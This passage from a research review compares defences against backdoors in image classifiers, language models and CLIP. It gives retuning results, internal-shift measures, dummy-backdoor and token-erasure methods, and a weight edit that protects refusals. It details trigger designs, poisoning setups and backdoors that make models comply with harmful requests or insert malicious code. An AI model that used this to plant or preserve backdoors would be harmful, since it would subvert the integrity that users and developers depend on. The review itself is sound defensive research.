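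On CIFAR-10, SAU had the lowest ordinary ASR of any defence except BI-BAU, but it had the highest retuned ASR. For example, the ASR of BadNets against SAU rose from 3.0% to 96.9% after retuning. A defender who chose between these methods by ordinary ASR could easily pick the one whose backdoors return most readily.

BI-BAU appears close to ideal unlearning on CIFAR-10 mostly because of one attack, Refool, which returned to an ASR of 70.8% even after ideal unlearning. Over the other nine attacks, the retuned ASR averaged 3.3% for ideal unlearning and 12.6% for BI-BAU. On Tiny ImageNet, the retuned ASR after BI-BAU was 96.7% for SIG and 66.7% for Narcissus, while neither attack returned at all after ideal unlearning.

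PAM did far worse here than in its own paper. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when the clean and backdoor tasks overlap. PAM's ASR after retuning was indeed 70 to 83% for Refool, SIG and Narcissus, three attacks that Min's team had not tested.

That can't explain the results for BadNets, where the two papers contradict each other. Both teams used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a poisoning ratio of 10% and five poisoned images for retuning. Min's team reports a retuned ASR of 1.5% for PAM and 100% for ANP, while Zhu and colleagues report 58.1% for PAM and 3.6% for ANP. The number of clean images may be part of the reason. Min's team used nearly 1,000, while Zhu and colleagues report using 0.02% of the training set, which would be only ten images, though this could be a misprint for 2%. A ranking of defences by retuned ASR clearly depends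 on how the test is run.

### Residue or ease of learning?

Retuned ASR measures how quickly a network learns the trigger. A high value is evidence of a leftover backdoor only if a network without one would learn the trigger more slowly. In the tests by Min's team, the never-poisoned network had an ASR of only 0.2% after retuning on the five poisoned BadNets images, while the networks treated with each of the five established defences reached 100%. A difference that large is hard to explain unless the treated networks kept something from the original backdoor.

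However, the test works only with a small number of poisoned images. Min's team kept the number low because ten BadNets images would have significantly raised the clean network's ASR too. Unlike the repaired networks, the control also never went through a defence. Pruning or fine-tuning might make a network quicker to learn any trigger, including one it has never seen. Putting a matching clean network through the same defence and then retuning it would distinguish this effect from a surviving backdoor, but neither retuning study does this.

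The network repaired with the real trigger doesn't fill this gap, because it was trained to ignore that trigger. On all three architectures that Min's team tested at 5% poison, its retuned ASR was slightly lower than the never-poisoned network's. A low retuned ASR may therefore reflect learned resistance to the trigger as well as the absence of a backdoor.

The Refool result on CIFAR-10 is the hardest to interpret. Ideal unlearning reduced the attack's ASR to 2.6%, but retuning raised it to 70.8%. Part of the backdoor may have survived even ideal unlearning, or the two poisoned images used for retuning may be enough to teach Refool to any CIFAR-10 network. Zhu and colleagues write that clean networks strongly resist the same test, which favours the first explanation, but their tables give no clean-network figure for Refool. On the other two datasets, Refool's ASR after ideal unlearning and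 retuning was 0.1% or less, so the backdoor does not return on every dataset.

The BEC might help, since it measures backdoor residue directly. Zhu and colleagues calculated it for several defences, on a scale where a network no more similar to the backdoored one than a clean network is would score 0.12. The next table averages their CIFAR-10 results over the seven attacks for which they report both measures.

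| Defence | Rescaled BEC | Retuned ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BI-BAU (untargeted) | 0.11 | 9.6 |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 71.2 |
| ANP | 0.48 | 44.1 |

The BEC and the retuned ASR rank the defences differently. The network repaired by SAU looks clean by its activations, yet it relearned the backdoors most easily. ANP left much more of the old activation pattern but had a lower retuned ASR than SAU or BTI-DBF. The BEC may be missing traces of the backdoor, since this version covers only the last ten convolutional layers. Alternatively, SAU's training may make a network quick to learn triggers in general. Plain adversarial training also had a high retuned ASR in the BI-BAU ablation, which is consistent with either explanation.

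A high retuned ASR is a concern for anyone who plans to fine-tune a repaired model on unchecked data, whichever explanation is right. It matters less if the model will be used without further training. But retuned ASR does not measure how much of the original backdoor is left, and defences may differ on it partly because some repaired networks learn more easily than others.

### Defences without a retuning result

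None of these comparisons includes TSBD, ULRL, OTBR or D3. In their main experiments on TSBD, Lin and colleagues do not retune the model with poisoned samples. The nearest evidence is that ordinary fine-tuning on clean images brought back a small part of the backdoors after weights were zeroed. The gradient penalty limited this return, but whether it would also slow relearning from poisoned data is unknown.

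It is particularly important to test ULRL (Min, Pham and Sun) this way, because it resets less of the classifier than FST does, and backdoors removed with FST still returned to 94%.

Some papers on newer defences do report retuning results. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) introduces OrthoPurify and tests it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Retuning on 50 poisoned samples restored a high ASR after Fine-Pruning or CLP. After OrthoPurify, the ASR rose much more slowly as the number of samples increased.

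## Language models and image-text models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Researchers have adapted some of the same ideas to models that write text and models that match images with text, but they have run far fewer comparisons, and several assumptions behind the image-classifier defences do not hold for them.

### What changes when the output is text

A backdoor can make a language model insult the user, refuse a harmless request, write malicious code or help with something dangerous. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) points out that this variety makes a backdoor harder to identify and remove. Neural Cleanse can try each of a classifier's classes in turn, but there is no list of every reply an attacker might want from a language model. ULRL has a similar problem. A language model's output layer has a neuron for each token (a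 word or part of a word), and a backdoor that makes the model reply in French can involve thousands of them, so there may not be just one or two outliers to reset.

The trigger is also harder to reconstruct, because it may be a rare word, a common phrase, a sentence structure or a literary style, and a defender can't adjust a word gradually as they can a pixel. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, lists this among the difficulties of language models. It adds that attackers can poison more stages of training, including pretraining, instruction tuning and learning from human feedback.

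Resetting weights is also riskier for language models. A few thousand clean images cover every class a CIFAR-10 network has to relearn, but no dataset of that size covers everything a language model can do, so fine-tuning may not restore abilities that a reset has destroyed.

### Does removing one backdoor remove others?

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether a defender who knows one trigger can use it to remove backdoors with unknown triggers. They use "unlearning" to mean training the model on text that contains the trigger but continues normally. This training lowers the model's error, whereas gradient ascent raises it. It corresponds to the "ideal unlearning" that Zhu and colleagues used as a reference for images.

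They used eight backdoors in four pairs. One pair switched the output to French or German, one made it positive or negative, one made it upper or lower case, and one produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". They planted all eight in four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, using 50 steps of further pretraining with 1% of the examples for each backdoor. Two Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from their original pretraining, so they added only the other six to these.

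The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time. Each removal took 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens of text, with the trigger in 1% of the samples. A control model was trained in the same way but without any triggers. To measure the ASR, they added each trigger to 1,000 new texts and checked the model's continuations.

Removing one backdoor often removed others, but not all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the Bob backdoor left it almost unchanged. The control training weakened none of them, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. Removing backdoors barely changed the model's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 62.6% before and between 62.1% and 62.7% afterwards.

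The Bob and Alice backdoors were the exception and still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of the other three types. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing the style or language of text.

The effect also held across stages of training. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other, although the model had learned both during pretraining. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened the French and German ones.

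#### Comparing the changes inside the model

To explain which backdoors disappear together, Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes that different removals cause. They gave the model text containing trigger $b$ and measured how far each removal had shifted the activations of every attention head and feed-forward block $\ell$. If $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ is the average shift after removing $b$ itself, and $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ is the shift after removing another backdoor $b'$, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is

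$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \bigl|\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_b^{(\ell)}\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on text with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, its distance from the French removal is 0.2. If removing the Bob backdoor shifts them by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, its distance is 0.6. The German removal is therefore the better substitute for the French one.

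The ASR stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and ASR was about 0.9 or higher for the larger Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 for the larger Gaperon model. For the smallest Llama model, the paper reports a mean of 0.875, but that figure comes from pooling all the backdoors. The eight separate correlations average only 0.66.

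These correlations don't show that similar internal changes cause the backdoors to disappear. Once a model stops responding to the French trigger, its activations on that trigger will probably resemble those of a model whose French backdoor was removed directly, so a small distance could be a result of the removal. Calculating the distance also requires the trigger, so a defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor.

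Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant and then remove their own backdoors, hoping this also removes an attacker's. The main doubt is whether this works for other kinds of trigger, since the models may just have learned to ignore groups of three odd words. In one test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak effect to their choice of backdoors, but tried no other pair.

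### Planting a dummy backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests much the same proposal on models that have learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The attacker's trigger is a long random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The defender uses 200 examples to plant another backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", then fine-tunes the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic".

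This can be expected to work because different triggers changed the model's activations in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and about 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types.

Iwahana's team compared the dummy backdoor with five other defences, two of them designed for backdoored language models. *BEEAR* (2024) assumes that triggers shift a model's internal representations in a fairly uniform direction. The defender searches for a shift that produces unwanted replies, then trains the model to reply safely despite it. The method resembles I-BAU, but I-BAU searches over pixels and BEEAR searches over internal representations, which, like pixels, can be changed gradually. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but has to specify which replies are unwanted. *CROW* (2024), from a group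 that includes the developers of ULRL, assumes that a backdoor disrupts how representations normally develop from layer to layer. It fine-tunes the model on clean text with a penalty for inconsistency between layers.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ASR is the percentage of 99 harmful requests that the model did not refuse when the attacker's trigger was present. Helpfulness is a score from 0 to 10 on ordinary questions, averaged over the three attacks.

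| Defence | ASR, random string | ASR, style | ASR, sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 | 5.4 |
| Pruning | 74.7 | 91.9 | 70.7 | 5.3 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 82.8 | 87.9 | 68.7 | 5.0 |
| CROW | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 | 5.1 |
| BEEAR | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 5.4 |

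BEEAR came second on ASR, but it lowered the helpfulness of the random-string model from 5.3 to 1.6, which makes that model nearly useless. CROW hardly weakened any of the backdoors. Both results come from a rival group, and defences for image classifiers have often done worse in other researchers' tests than in the papers that introduced them. Kim and colleagues conclude from earlier work that defences such as BEEAR and CROW vary in effectiveness across models and attacks.

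The pruning result is weak evidence about pruning as a backdoor defence. Iwahana's team trained a small set of extra weights (LoRA) instead of the whole model, then pruned by setting the smallest half of those weights to zero. Methods such as CLP and MNP instead identify unusually large weights. The comparison also omits reinitialisation and clean unlearning. No study appears to directly compare unlearning, backdoor-specific pruning and reinitialisation on language models that generate text, so the rankings from image classifiers remain untested on those models.

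The experiments use *BackdoorLLM*'s code. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) is a benchmark that does for language models some of what BackdoorBench does for image classifiers, but it doesn't fill this gap. The findings that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* highlights from it are about attacks, including an indication that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors.

#### What the defender has to guess

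A dummy backdoor works well only if it has the same purpose as the attacker's. One that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different purposes, but this would take more resources and might make the model less useful.

They did remove backdoors that made Mistral-7B begin its replies with "You are stupid". The ASR fell from at least 96% to at most 3%, although helpfulness also fell, from about 4.6 to 4.0. However, the dummy in this test produced the same phrase as the attacker's backdoor, and a real defender would rarely know that phrase. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that fixed-sentence backdoors are hard to remove indirectly.

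The random string was also an easy case. Before the defender planted anything, adding "BadMagic" to harmful requests already made the Llama model comply with 33% of them, compared with 5% without a trigger. The model had apparently learned to respond to strange words in general. In the other two attacks, "BadMagic" raised compliance to only 9% at most, so their removal is better evidence that the defence can work on a different kind of trigger. The researchers did not test an attacker who deliberately makes the two backdoors dissimilar.

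### Erasing suspicious words

The nearest equivalent of reinitialisation acts on a model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, assume that the defender controls training and has the poisoned data. They found that training only the embeddings changed those of trigger words much more than others. Their method, BTU, flags the tokens whose embeddings change most over three rounds of this training. It then copies values from the padding token, which carries no meaning, over the parts of those embeddings that changed most, and fine-tunes the model on a little clean data.

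On a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, BTU cut the ASR from 100% to 6.0% when the triggers were rare words and to 5.5% when the trigger was a common sentence. It cut the ASR from 54.7% to 6.8% for a Bible-style trigger and from 90.5% to 24.4% for a sentence-structure trigger. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.7% of the data, BTU left an ASR of 7.4%, while the six other defences in that test each left at least 38%.

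BTU wasn't always the best defence. On news headlines, the sentence-structure attack still had a success rate of 37.4% after BTU. CUBE, which uses clustering to remove poisoned samples, reduced it to 3.9%, though its accuracy was three points lower.

An ablation suggests why overwriting works. When Jiang and colleagues instead restored the flagged embeddings to their values before training, the common-sentence trigger still had an ASR of 99.9%, presumably because the rest of the network had learned to recognise the sentence from its ordinary embeddings. BTU seems to succeed by making the model partly unable to process those words. A review classifier can often do without a few words, but a model that writes text may need them. BTU reduced the ASR to 5.2% and 22.1% for two attacks on LLaMA2-7B, but the task was still to classify reviews. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it works on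 more advanced language models.

### Removing a direction without weakening refusals

Kim and colleagues edit the weights directly, without further training. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the trigger, because the defender compares average activations with and without it to find a backdoor direction $b$ in each layer. Simply deleting this direction made the model produce more harmful replies, because the direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. A defence can therefore remove a backdoor but make the model less safe, and accuracy on ordinary tasks would not reveal this.

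NEEDLE avoids this by finding four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and changing each output matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that is perpendicular to the refusal directions. For example, suppose the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the only refusal direction is (1, 0). Then $u$ is (0, 0.8), and the edit changes an output of (1, 1) to (1, −0.75). The new output has no component along the backdoor direction, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and its refusal component is still 1. The closer the two directions are, the shorter $u$ is and the larger the edit must be.

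Of the defences that Kim and colleagues tested, NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate and changed the model's ordinary output least. Its attack success rate was 0% for attacks that insert malicious code. Yu had much less success deleting a single trigger direction from image classifiers, but that method changed only the final features, while NEEDLE edits the weights in layers 12 to 34.

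Two other defences resemble image methods. *Lethe* (2025) trains a second model on clean data and merges it with the backdoored one, much as OTBR mixes two sets of weights. *Plato's Form* (2026) uses pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn what backdoors typically change, then suppresses similar components in the suspect model. It reports balancing backdoor removal and usefulness better than six other defences on two language models.

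### CLIP, BadCLIP and CleanCLIP

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and learns to give an image and its caption similar representations. It can classify an image without further training by choosing the class name that matches best. An attack can therefore have a target class, even though CLIP has no classifier layer to reset.

Zhu and colleagues adapted BI-BAU to CLIP by replacing the classification loss with CLIP's matching loss and updating only the image encoder. They used ImageNet-1K to plant two backdoors, one with BadNets and one with BadCLIP, which was designed for models like CLIP and resists removal by fine-tuning. The defender had 50,000 clean image-caption pairs. The baseline was CleanCLIP, a 2023 defence that fine-tunes the model on clean pairs while also training each encoder separately on altered versions of its inputs.

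After the CleanCLIP defence was applied, the BadCLIP attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.1%. CleanCLIP weakened the BadNets attack, but retuning the model on a few poisoned samples raised its ASR to 42.7%. Zhu and colleagues report that BI-BAU kept the ASR low for both attacks, before and after retuning, with a slight loss of accuracy.

This is encouraging because the defence worked at the scale of ImageNet-1K, where most of the defences Abad and colleagues tested had failed. But CLIP had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs, so repairing it differs from repairing a classifier trained only on ImageNet. The experiment also covers only two attacks and one other defence, which uses neither pruning nor reinitialisation, and no study appears to compare unlearning, pruning and reinitialisation on image-text models. BI-BAU leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the results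 don't show whether it could remove a backdoor placed there.
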